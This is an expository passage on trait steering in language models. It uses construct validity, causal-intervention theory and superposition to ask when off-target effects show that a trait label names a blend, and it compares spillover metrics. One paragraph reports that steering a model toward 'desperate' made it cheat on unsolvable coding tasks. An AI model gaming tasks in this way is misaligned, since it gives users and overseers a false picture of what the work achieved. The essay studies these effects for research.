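# Off-target effects of trait steering as evidence about what trait labels name

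## What is trait steering, and what would make a trait label pure?

Trait steering is a way to change how a language model behaves without retraining it. Researchers find a pattern of numbers inside the model that goes with a trait, such as optimism or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and strengthen or weaken that pattern as the model writes. They call the pattern a trait direction and label it with the trait's name. Steering a model along a trait direction usually changes both the trait and other things.

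For example, Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, had three open-weight models grade 4,500 simulated student answers to ten science and English questions. Each model graded all the answers unsteered, and again while steered toward or away from one of seven traits. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was steered away from "evil", its average mark for the same answers rose by 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1, from a starting point of 0.525. Steering never moved the average of either of the other two models, both Qwen, by more than 0.030.

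The target effect of steering is the change in the labelled trait, and any other change is an off-target effect, or spillover. Lenient marking looks like spillover from steering with the "evil" direction. But the label "evil" may cover generosity as well as a wish to harm, the direction may contain something unrelated to evil, or steering that strongly might have disrupted the marking whatever the direction's label. The question is when spillover shows that a trait label names a mixture of factors rather than a single disposition.

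### Building and applying a trait direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from them and adds the result to them. The running total is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are the activations that most steering studies work with. Every later layer takes the whole total as input, so a number that researchers add halfway up the stack can affect all the computation after that point. This is why steering works, and it is also a reason to expect side effects.

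Most of the recent studies build their directions with the pipeline from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (Chen et al., 2025). The paper presents it on two open-weight models, mainly with evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). The pipeline automatically builds a direction from a trait's name and a plain-language description, so it is easy to apply to many traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies it to 240.

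Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) detail the steps of the pipeline in *PERSONA*, where they apply it to the Big Five personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A strong language model takes a description of a trait and writes five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), forty questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring rubric. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other discourages it. For "evil", Wu and Henriksson used prompts such as "Your responses should demonstrate evil intentions, focusing on harming people and causing suffering." The model under study answers half the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the researchers keep the other half for testing. Wu and Henriksson also discarded any answer that scored below 50 out of 100 for trait expression or for coherence.

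The researchers then record the activations at a chosen layer, average them over the tokens of each answer, and subtract one group's mean from the other's:

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Subtracting one mean from the other cancels whatever the two groups of answers share on average and leaves their average difference, the vector v. The subtraction doesn't single out the trait named by the label, so if the answers written under "evil" prompts also happen to be shorter or more emotional than the rest, some of that difference ends up in v.

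To steer, researchers add a multiple of v to the activations h as the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes toward the trait, and a negative α pushes away from it. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) mapped 53 traits by adding v at a single layer with strengths from 0 to 2.5.

Strengths from different studies are not comparable. Wu and Henriksson multiplied the raw difference of means by 2, while *Persona Non Grata* (2026) first rescales each direction to a length of one. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) added the direction at every layer but only at the last token of the input, and answers turned to gibberish once α went beyond 0.4 in either direction. Studies also choose layers differently. Wu and Henriksson used a fixed layer near the middle of each model, whereas *Multi-Trait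 Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a search for the layer with the most trait expression among those where coherence stayed at 50 or above. Such a search already trades the target effect against one off-target effect, loss of coherence, before anyone reports a result.

### How a judge model scores the result

A judge model, which is a second language model armed with the rubric, reads the steered answers and scores each for the trait from 0 to 100. Feng and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini. These are some of their average scores:

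| Trait direction | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 | α = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The first two rows show what a working trait direction looks like. "Dependable" starts near the ceiling and has little room to rise, and Feng and colleagues attribute the resistance of "self-interested" to safety training. But all of these numbers are target effects, so a direction that blended outgoingness with wordiness could produce the same top row.

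The scores are also somewhat circular, because the prompts that build the direction and the rubric used to grade it come from the same description of the trait. Zeng and colleagues compared their judge, gpt-oss-20b, with GPT-4.1-mini on the same steered answers for three traits and got similar curves. This agreement is reassuring about the judges, but it isn't evidence about whether the rubric describes one disposition.

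A judge that looks for a trait in the wording can also miss it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives an example, though it studies emotions rather than traits. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward "desperate" made it cheat more often on coding tasks it could not solve honestly, and in some cases the text showed no sign of emotion. A judge reading those answers for desperation would have recorded the cheating, which is the spillover, but not the target effect.

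### Constructs and their purity

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that researchers cannot measure directly. It contrasts height, which a ruler measures directly, with openness to experience, which psychologists infer from answers and behaviour. The paper treats the capabilities of language models as constructs too. Traits such as "evil" or "agreeable" are constructs in the same sense.

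Construct purity is the degree to which a label picks out one disposition and not a mixture of separable factors. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* pictures the pure case as a single line on which every person or test item has a place. If "agreeable" combines warmth with a reluctance to contradict, two models could both score 60, one for being warm and the other for never objecting, and the score would be a poor guide to what either does next. Smith, McCarthy and Zapolski (2009), in *On the Value of Homogeneous Constructs for Construct Validation*, argue that clinical psychologists should test their theories on measures of single, homogeneous constructs.

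A pure trait can show up in more than one behaviour. A cautious person drives slowly and also buys insurance, and nobody concludes that caution is two things. It counts against purity if one part of the trait can change while another stays the same. A long list of side effects is therefore not enough to show that a label is impure.

Psychologists face a similar problem when they check whether a test measures the trait it is meant to measure or a different one. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and tabulating all the correlations. Different measures of the same trait should agree with each other (convergent validity). They should also agree more than measures of different traits do, which is evidence that a measure of one trait does not merely track another (discriminant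 validity).

Tests often fail the second requirement, though it sounds trivial. Campbell and Fiske reprint a 1934 study that scored schoolchildren's traits from classmates' ratings and from a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only .13 with courtesy scores from the word-association test. The ratings reflected the method far more than the trait. Campbell and Fiske also examine a test of "social intelligence". Its comprehension subtest correlated at .48 with comprehension on an ordinary test of mental alertness, but at only .30 and .31 with the other two social subtests they tabulated. They concluded that the figures did not support social intelligence as a separate dimension.

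Campbell and Fiske were concerned with correlations across people, while a steering experiment intervenes on one model and measures what changes. Their logic still applies if judge scores, questionnaires and behavioural tests count as the methods. They cite an early finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at .63, which more plausibly reflects a bias in the raters than a real link between the two traits. If one judge model scores every trait, its general impression of the responses could shift all the scores in the same way, and this halo effect would look like spillover.

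Discriminant validity can also never be complete. As Campbell and Fiske point out, a researcher can show that a measure of trait A overlaps little with measures of B and C, but can conclude nothing about the traits left out. Similarly, if a steering study tests four other traits and finds no spillover, the steering direction may still affect traits the study didn't test.

### One word for several things, several words for one

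In *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, Wulff and Mata (2025) describe the jingle fallacy as treating measures as equivalent because they share a label. For example, one scale measures "orderliness" with the item "I do unexpected things" and another with "I can never find anything". The jangle fallacy is treating one thing as two because it has two labels. For example, "grit" and "conscientiousness" can both be measured with the item "I finish whatever I begin". Wulff and Mata cite a count of more than 38,000 constructs in a single database of psychological tests, which leaves many opportunities for both mistakes. According to *Beyond redundancy*, jangle errors get most of the attention because standard tests of discriminant validity can catch them.

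Lists of traits for steering invite both errors. Zeng and colleagues' inventory contains "adaptable" twice, once for software agents completing tasks and once for elementary school teaching, and the shared word doesn't guarantee that the disposition is the same. Conversely, Feng and colleagues found that their vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point partly in the same direction, which they attribute to texts where anxiety and inattention occur together. This overlap suggests jangle but doesn't establish it. Wu and Henriksson's own terminology provides a small example. They list "good" as the opposite of "evil", but later call the grader they had steered away from evil "empathetic", their word for the opposite of "apathetic".

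### A mixed vector is not a mixed trait

When two measures of a trait fail to agree, Campbell and Fiske advise, one or both measures may be faulty, or the trait may be "not a functional unity". Off-target effects of steering have the same two possible explanations, which discussions of spillover easily blur. The vector may be mixed, meaning that it carries something besides the trait, or the trait may be mixed, meaning that its label covers several dispositions however carefully anyone builds the vector.

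A little algebra helps, on the simplifying assumption that activations are sums of separate contributions. Let a be the direction for malice and b the direction for brevity. If answers under "evil" prompts are more malicious by an amount p and briefer by an amount q, the subtraction gives

v = pa + qb

and steering with v makes the model both nastier and terser. This is a mixed direction, and malice may still be perfectly single. The cure is to choose contrasts for which q is zero. For each Big Five trait, *Persona Non Grata* uses 200 pairs of sentences matched for length, topic and syntax. The precaution is not idle. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), researchers used persona vectors to compute trait scores for chatbots' system prompts, noticed that shorter prompts scored higher, and began varying length on purpose. Prompt length is no part of anyone's idea of a trait.

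Suppose that malice itself consists of hostility, c, and indifference to suffering, d, and that a model can show either without the other. Then a = rc + sd for some amounts r and s, and matching the sentences for length doesn't separate them, because both belong to what the label means. But prompts that happen to elicit only hostility would yield a clean vector for one half of a mixed trait, so either claim can be true while the other is false.

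Strauss and Smith (2009) point out in *Construct Validity* that every test of how measures relate evaluates both the measures and the theory behind them. A single instance of spillover is ambiguous in the same way. Rebuilding the direction from different contrasts can reduce this ambiguity. Spillover that came from brevity should fade once the contrasting texts match in length, whereas spillover between hostility and indifference may survive, in proportions that vary with the prompts. However, there may be no uniquely correct vector. Zeng and colleagues cite a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) that steering vectors are non-identifiable, meaning that observations do not single out one answer.

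In all three models, steering toward "evil" or "impolite" made grading harsher, and steering toward "good" or "optimistic" made it more lenient, which would fit a general favourableness that several of the vectors carry. But steering gpt-oss-20b toward "hallucinating" also raised its marks, by 0.142, and Wu and Henriksson suggest that this happened for a different reason, because a grader with a less reliable grasp of facts misses mistakes. Since their experiment used one direction per trait in each model, it cannot show whether the effect of "evil" on grading came from the contrast prompts or is part of what the word names.

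## Why might spillover mean that a label names a blend?

Steering toward "optimistic" made Wu and Henriksson's graders more lenient. One possible conclusion is that "optimistic" names a blend of two dispositions, such as expecting things to go well and seeing the good in what is already there, since only seeing the good has an obvious bearing on marks. The argument for this conclusion rests on four premises:

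1. The label names one disposition.
2. Steering changes that disposition and nothing else.
3. The other behaviour (here, marking) does not depend on that disposition.
4. The score for the other behaviour measures only that behaviour.

If all four premises hold, marks should not change. They rise, so at least one premise is false, but the result doesn't show which. Anyone who concludes that the label names a blend rejects premise 1 and keeps the other three, and needs a further reason to do so.

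Spillover also occurs between properties that nobody would call blends of each other. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate sentences while controlling four properties: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject matter. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many separate features, and found that most features responded to only one property. Yet steering the feature most closely tied to one property often changed several others. If steering a feature for tense also changed a sentence's sentiment, that wouldn't show that "past tense" names a blend of time and sentiment.

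At least six explanations could account for the lenient marking, and they predict different results in further experiments:

| Explanation | In the example | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed trait | "Optimistic" covers expecting good outcomes and seeing the good in things | Some directions raise one part without the other, and the effect on marks depends on which part they raise |
| Mixed direction | The prompts for optimistic answers also invited praise for other people's work | Marks stop rising when researchers rebuild the direction from better-balanced texts |
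| Downstream effect | Optimism is one disposition, and an optimistic grader gives doubtful answers the benefit of the doubt | Every clean way of raising optimism raises marks, but making the grader lenient does not make it optimistic |
| Superposition | The model stores optimism along a direction that overlaps with its direction for large numbers | Spillover follows the angles between directions, and links things with no connection in meaning |
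| General damage | The push is so strong that the grader misses mistakes | Random directions of the same length do similar harm, and the harm fades at lower strengths while the trait remains visible |
| Overlapping scores | The judge model treats a high mark as a sign of optimism | The two scores also rise and fall together in unsteered answers |

Of the explanations for spillover, only a mixed trait counts against construct purity. If the spillover is a downstream effect, it shows what the trait does and doesn't make the label wrong. Several of these explanations can be true at once, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

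### Fat-handed interventions

Philosophers of causation call an intervention fat-handed if it affects the outcome by some route other than the variable the experimenter set out to change. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, starts from the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention on a cause X to find its effect on an outcome Y. The intervention must take control of X away from its usual causes. Any effect it has on Y must go through X, which is the condition a fat-handed intervention breaks. It must also be statistically independent of other causes of Y that act by separate routes.

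Steering doesn't fully control X either. It adds αv to the activations the prompt produced, so a gloomy prompt can still make a model gloomier than a cheerful one would. Such interventions are called "soft", and Dong notes that researchers can still learn about causes from them. Fat-handedness is a more serious problem for interpreting spillover.

Dong uses obesity as one example. Suppose one trial reduces obesity through exercise and another through diet, and fewer people die in the exercise trial. Because of such differences, the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman argued that it may be better to study diet and exercise than obesity. Dong replies that the whole difference may come from the other benefits of exercise, in which case there is nothing wrong with obesity as a variable. If separate data showed how much exercise lowers mortality in ways that don't involve weight, researchers could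 subtract that amount.

With total cholesterol, the problem is the variable itself. It has two main components, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Even a perfect intervention on the total has no definite effect on heart disease, because the result depends on which component changed. Dong would replace total cholesterol with its components if the ambiguity is large enough to matter.

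A mixed direction is like the obesity trials, while a mixed trait is like total cholesterol. If "optimistic" is mixed in this way, two directions that raise the optimism score equally could raise marks by very different amounts, even after researchers remove every nuisance from both. Mild mixing may still be worth tolerating, because broad trait labels share an advantage that Dong attributes to coarse variables: they are often easier to measure and cover more cases than their parts.

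Psychological interventions can also change several things at once. Therapy for insomnia, for example, often both restricts the time patients spend in bed and tries to change their beliefs about sleep. Markus Eronen (2020) argues in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* that psychological interventions are typically "fat-handed" in this way, and that measurement problems make it hard to estimate how fat-handed a particular intervention was.

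Researchers who steer language models are better off in one respect, because they know exactly which numbers they added and can reset the model and try again. But this doesn't tell them what the numbers mean. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, distinguishes the object that researchers build, usually a vector, from the model's actual representation of the concept. The object may be a poor match for that representation.

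In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call a vector that reliably makes a model more polite a "control handle" on politeness. They say it may still mix several concepts or rely on a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use, and that other vectors might work equally well. To show that the vector corresponds to a single variable inside the model, they would want evidence that it works on new kinds of text, that its effects are specific, and ideally that it combines predictably with the model's other computations.

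### A mixed direction and a real effect with the same numbers

Suppose steering raises a model's optimism score by 1 and its leniency score by 0.6, each on its own scale. Let a be a direction that changes optimism by 1, and let l be a direction that changes leniency by 1 and leaves optimism unchanged.

Under the mixed-direction explanation, optimism has no influence on leniency. The prompts that asked for optimism also invited praise, so the researchers ended up with

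v = a + 0.6l

and the 0.6 comes from the second term.

Under the downstream explanation, the researchers' direction is clean, v = a. But later layers make the model more lenient as it becomes more optimistic:

leniency = 0.6 × optimism + u

where u is everything else that affects leniency. Adding v again raises optimism by 1 and leniency by 0.6.

In both cases, doubling the steering strength gives a target effect of 2 and an off-target effect of 1.2, and the specificity ratio (the target effect divided by the largest off-target effect) is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Testing more prompts would only make the estimate of 0.6 more precise.

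Changing the direction does help tell the two explanations apart. The researchers could rewrite the prompts so that none of them mentions other people's work, and collect answers to questions that give the model no work to judge, such as whether next year's harvest will be good. If the original direction was mixed, the new one lacks the 0.6l term, and steering with it no longer changes leniency. If optimism really makes the model lenient, the new direction is still a, and leniency still rises by 0.6.

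They could also steer toward "lenient" and check whether optimism changes. If optimism causes leniency and not the reverse, steering along a clean leniency direction leaves optimism unchanged. If the same careless habit shaped both sets of prompts, the leniency direction is l + 0.6a, and steering along it raises optimism by 0.6.

| Experiment | Mixed direction | Downstream effect |
|---|---|---|
| Steer with the original optimism direction, measure leniency | 0.6 | 0.6 |
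| Steer with the rebuilt optimism direction, measure leniency | 0 | 0.6 |
| Steer with a leniency direction, measure optimism | 0.6 | 0 |

Steering toward leniency is the less dependable test. If only the optimism prompts were written carelessly, the leniency direction would not be mixed with optimism, and steering along it would leave the optimism score unchanged under either explanation. If each direction changes both scores, the two dispositions may strengthen each other, or the two labels may name one disposition. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports effects that differ by direction.

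Rebuilding the direction can also go wrong if researchers balance the texts on the behaviour they are investigating. Suppose that optimism does cause leniency, and that they keep only pairs of optimistic and pessimistic answers that are equally lenient. Optimism alone would make the optimistic answers more lenient by 0.6, so u must be 0.6 lower in those answers for the pairs to be equal. The new direction is therefore a − 0.6l, and steering with it changes leniency by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The researchers would then dismiss the spillover as an artefact, when they had turned a clean direction into a mixed one that hides a real effect. It is safer to match the texts on things that the trait doesn't influence.

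*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that some imbalance can remain even when researchers deliberately try to balance everything else. Its remedy is to compare the target class with the average of several classes, then suppress the variation that the target shares with the others.

Most of a direction's apparent effect can come from an incidental feature of the questions used to build it. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered four models on multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built their directions from questions in which A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. On new questions in the same format, steering shifted the log-probability of the target answer relative to its rival by 4.63. They then reversed the letters without changing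 the directions, so that A stood for expected and C for taboo. Steering still shifted the models by 3.19 toward the letter that had originally marked the target answer, but by only 0.02 toward the answer with the intended meaning.

A component with 15.4% of the direction's squared length carried 96.3% of the letter effect, so a nuisance can dominate the result even when it is a small part of the vector. When the models had to judge how one sentence bears on another, steering again followed the letters more than the meanings on average, but it followed the meanings more when they judged whether actions were bad, acceptable or good. The experiment tested judgements rather than traits, but it is a good model for trait studies because it keeps the direction fixed and changes only what the competing explanations disagree about.

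### Superposition

Language models probably represent far more concepts than their activations have dimensions. At most d directions can be at right angles to each other in d dimensions, so if a model represents more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against the idea that better vectors could give perfectly independent control, and argues that even logically independent concepts will interfere with each other.

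Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It can work well as long as only a few features are active at a time, because later computation can filter out small amounts of interference.

The smallest example has three concepts in two dimensions. Say they are optimism, rhyme and French, and the model spaces their directions 120 degrees apart:

optimism = (1, 0)
rhyme = (−1/2, √3/2)
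French = (−1/2, −√3/2)

If the model computes the amount of each concept with a dot product, a step of length one along the optimism direction raises optimism by 1 and lowers rhyme and French by 0.5 each. The label names only optimism, and the direction is exactly the one the model uses for optimism, so balancing the texts would not remove this spillover.

Researchers could instead choose a direction at right angles to rhyme, such as (√3/2, 1/2). Rhyme would then not change, but optimism would change by 0.87 and French by −0.87. The side effect on French would be larger than before, and the specificity ratio would fall from 2 to 1.

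The sign of the push can matter too. If negative readings have no effect on later layers, a push toward optimism affects rhyme and French only where they were already present. A push away from optimism raises both readings by 0.5 and might produce rhyme and French where they were absent.

Real models have many more dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so accidental overlap should produce many faint effects and few large ones. A model could place related concepts closer together, but that overlap would not be accidental, and it would be harder to tell superposition from a link between the concepts themselves.

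The side effects that Ong and colleagues measured don't look like the result of accidental overlap between steering directions. They steered each of three models along directions for about 50 behaviours and scored every answer for 67 behaviours. The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in how strongly steering one behaviour affected the other. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers explained about 64% of the variance in the side effects. However, the cosines compare vectors that researchers built, and if those vectors are blends, the cosines could misstate the overlap between the model's own directions.

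### Strong pushes and overlapping scores

The activations that a model produces on ordinary text occupy only part of the activation space. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) treats them as lying on a curved surface, or manifold, and contrasts steering along this surface with the usual method of adding a vector, which moves activations in a straight line. Moving far enough in a straight line takes them off the surface. Later layers then receive activations unlike those they were trained on, which could impair many abilities whatever the direction's label.

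If general damage explains the lenient marking, the leniency should increase quickly above some steering strength and largely disappear below it. If the leniency comes from a mixed direction or a downstream effect, it should shrink roughly in proportion to the target effect as steering is reduced, at least while responses are close to linear. Steering along a random direction of the same length is another useful but imperfect comparison. A model may be much less sensitive to a random push than to a push along a direction it uses, so a harmless random direction doesn't prove that the trait direction did no damage.

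Ong and colleagues used both checks. They found the range of strengths at which steering along each direction did not make the text degenerate, then steered at five strengths within that range. Between 33% and 50% of the behaviour pairs they tested were significantly linked, and the median link changed the judge's score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain most of these side effects.

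They also tested whether the scores overlap. If the judge model can't distinguish two behaviours, it should also confuse them in unsteered answers. But the strongest pattern in the unsteered scores explained only 8.6% to 10.0% of their variance, compared with about 64% for the strongest pattern under steering. Response length accounted for at most 19% of the links. A second judge from a different model family agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93), though both could still confuse the same behaviours.

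These controls make it likely that steering itself links the behaviours, but they can't show why. Steering toward "initiative" affected 36 other behaviours in one model. The label may cover several dispositions, the contrasting prompts may also have differed in how much elaboration they encouraged, or a model that takes the initiative may have more to explain.

### When nothing else moves

A lack of spillover doesn't prove that a label names a single disposition either, since a study can miss effects on anything it didn't test. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet can distinguish them. Similarly, a blend may look like one disposition until someone runs a test to which its parts respond differently.

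The parts of a blend may also always move together. Suppose that every prompt that makes a model expect good outcomes also makes it see the good in things. A direction built from these prompts will raise both, and a judge whose rubric for optimism mentions both will record a strong target effect and no spillover, even though the direction is a blend.

More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal a blend. Joshi and colleagues point out that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases where one changes and the other doesn't. Mueller and colleagues add that no method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions, although a few examples in which the concepts differ can be enough in principle. In their experiments, probes (simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from activations) worked equally well until the correlation between two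 concepts in the training data passed 0.5, and then got worse.

The parts of a blend can also cancel out. If seeing the good in answers raises marks by 0.6 and high expectations of students lower them by 0.6, steering both together leaves marks unchanged. The label would then pass a test for spillover onto marking because its parts offset each other. A better test is therefore to guess what the parts are and try to move each without the other, rather than count how many other behaviours stay the same.

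### Dissociations in neuropsychology

Neuropsychologists have long used this strategy to tell mental abilities apart. After brain surgery in 1953, the patient H.M. could no longer form lasting new memories of events, but he could still repeat a short string of digits. This dissociation suggests that short-term and long-term memory are separate. But on its own, it might only mean that lasting memories are harder to form and so more vulnerable to any damage. Another patient, K.F., had the opposite pattern: he could repeat only a digit or two but learned new material normally over longer periods. Two opposite cases like these form a double dissociation, which a difference in difficulty doesn't easily explain.

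Spillover is the reverse of a dissociation, because two things change together. Neuropsychologists are wary of inferring a shared faculty from such joint changes, since a stroke damages whatever tissue lies in its path. People with Gerstmann syndrome have trouble with writing, arithmetic, telling left from right and identifying their own fingers. One explanation is that these abilities depend on neighbouring tissue rather than a common faculty, which would make the stroke fat-handed in the sense used above.

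The counterpart in steering would be one direction that makes a model expect good outcomes without making it more generous about existing work, and another that makes it more generous without changing what it expects. Finding both would be much better evidence that "optimistic" names a blend than any amount of spillover onto marking. But the objections to dissociations in neuropsychology apply here too.

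Dunn and Kirsner argued in 1988 that a single underlying process can produce dissociations if two tests are sensitive to it over different ranges. This could happen in steering. Feng and colleagues' "dependable" score began near its ceiling, so another score with more room to rise would seem to move independently of it. State-trace analysis addresses this problem by plotting two scores against each other across many conditions. If all the points fall on a single rising or falling curve, one disposition is enough to explain them.

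David Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) raises a deeper objection, which is that separable effects don't require separate parts. Plaut examined a simulated reading network that had no separate components for concrete and abstract words. Damage in some places impaired abstract words more, while damage elsewhere impaired concrete words more. Plaut also found that equally severe lesions had such varied effects that single cases were risky to interpret. A researcher who builds a hundred trait directions and reports only the two that dissociate best runs a similar risk.

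Steering has some advantages over brain damage as a source of evidence. Researchers can measure the same model with and without the push, vary its strength and reverse its sign, whereas a neuropsychologist rarely has a full set of scores from before the injury. But a strong push can put a model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. If one disposition changes without the other only under such a push, the two may still function as a single disposition in normal use, so a dissociation found by steering is more convincing if ordinary prompts can produce it too.

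## How do studies measure and report spillover?

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early study that used the same set of tests to measure the side effects of steering along many directions. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet along 29 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in its activations. They picked features linked to social bias and politics, with labels such as "gender bias awareness" and "pro-life, anti-abortion". For each feature, they ran two tests of general ability, multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration, and a benchmark covering nine kinds of social bias.

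Anthropic tried strengths from −20 to 20 to find where the model still worked. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, held up between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply beyond that. Anthropic called this range the "sweet spot" and measured bias only within it. Outside the range, at a strength of 12, the gender feature made the model answer a prompt about a nurse by talking about elementary school teachers (Durmus, 2024, *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*).

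Spillover also occurred inside the usable range. Moving the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. The labels came from the texts on which each feature was active, and this one was not especially active on texts about age bias. The label therefore described what activates the feature, which may not match the effect of steering with it.

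On the political questions, the anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as its label would suggest, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. The feature with the immigration label changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points. Its full description is narrower than its label and concerns immigrants taking jobs from native workers, which may be why it had so little effect on views about immigration in general.

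The two topics are also linked without steering. Durmus gave the model prompts describing a political position and asked the same questions. A prompt that generally supported abortion rights produced 12.8% anti-abortion answers and 16.3% anti-immigration answers, while one that generally opposed abortion produced 83.0% and 51.45%. The off-target change was half the size of the target change, close to the proportion for the steered feature. The spillover may therefore come from an association between the two opinions in the model rather than from a badly made feature. However, a prompt strongly in favour of abortion rights produced 40.85% anti-immigration answers, which a simple left-right scale can't explain.

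Other steering papers often reported less. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* argued that many of them either ignored the loss of general performance or measured it in ways that made it look small.

### From a row of effects to a single number

The full result of a study like this is a matrix with a row for each direction and a column for each outcome. Let y_j be the unsteered score on outcome j, and let y_j(i) be the score when researchers steer toward trait i. Each cell is the difference:

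M_ij = y_j(i) − y_j

Cells whose direction and outcome have the same label are target effects, and the rest are off-target effects. Studies of the Big Five report five-by-five tables. Ong and colleagues built a table with 67 columns, in which each cell is a slope, the average change in a behaviour's score as steering strength increases.

Since a large matrix is hard to take in, studies usually summarise it. Suppose that steering toward "optimistic" raises optimism by 0.8, raises leniency by 0.4, lowers caution by 0.2 and raises wordiness by 0.1, all on the same scale. Four summaries of this invented row are:

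- largest cross-trait effect = max |M_ij| over the off-target outcomes = 0.4
- specificity ratio = |target effect| / largest cross-trait effect = 0.8 / 0.4 = 2.0
- root mean square = √((0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1²) / 3) = √0.07 ≈ 0.26
- signed mean = (0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.1

By the specificity ratio, the direction is only twice as good at changing optimism as it is at changing something else. By the signed mean, it hardly changes anything else. The root mean square lies in between, because squaring stops the rise in leniency and the fall in caution from cancelling. Other rows with the same target effect can agree with this one on one summary and differ on the rest:

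| Off-target effects | Specificity ratio | Root mean square | Signed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.26, 0.26, 0.26 | 3.1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.4, −0.4, 0 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same root mean square but suggest different explanations. An equal rise in three unrelated scores looks like a halo effect in the judge model or a general change in style. If the rise is concentrated in leniency, researchers have a particular second factor to look for.

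Every summary also depends on which outcomes the researchers chose to test. If they add nine outcomes that steering doesn't affect, the root mean square of the first row falls from 0.26 to 0.13, and the signed mean falls to 0.025. The specificity ratio stays at 2.0. Adding outcomes can lower this ratio but never raise it, since a new outcome might have the largest effect. A ratio from a study with five outcomes is therefore not comparable with one from a study with 67.

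The specificity ratio comes from Yap (2026), *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, in which the model acts as an agent that can search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Yap expresses each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their standard deviation, and takes absolute values before computing the ratio. This discards the sign of both the target effect and the spillover. At a strength of 2, the "persistence" and "deference" directions each changed their own trait by −0.52. Both directions reduced the trait they were named for, but the formula counts each as a target effect of 0.52.

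*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) subtracts spillover from the target effect, instead of dividing, to get the net steering effect. A judge compares each steered answer with the unsteered one and decides whether the steered answer puts more emphasis on a given value. The target effect is the percentage of comparisons the steered answer wins on the value it was steered toward, and spillover is its average percentage on the other values. If the net effect is zero, steering has raised every value alike and gives no control over any particular one. The measure therefore detects a general halo well, but it misses effects that cancel. Win rates of 80% and 20% on two other values average 50%, the same as if steering had affected neither. Win rates also measure how often an answer changed, not how much.

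### Effectiveness and entanglement

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measure target effects and spillover on different scales. Let y be a score between 0 and 1 before steering and y′ the same score afterwards. Effectiveness is the gain on each target dataset as a share of the room left for improvement, averaged over those datasets:

effectiveness = mean of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

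Entanglement is the root mean square of the raw changes on all the other datasets:

entanglement = √(mean of (y′ − y)²)

If steering raises the target score from 0.90 to 0.92, the change counts as 0.2, the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closes (0.02 / 0.10). The same increase in an off-target score counts as 0.02.

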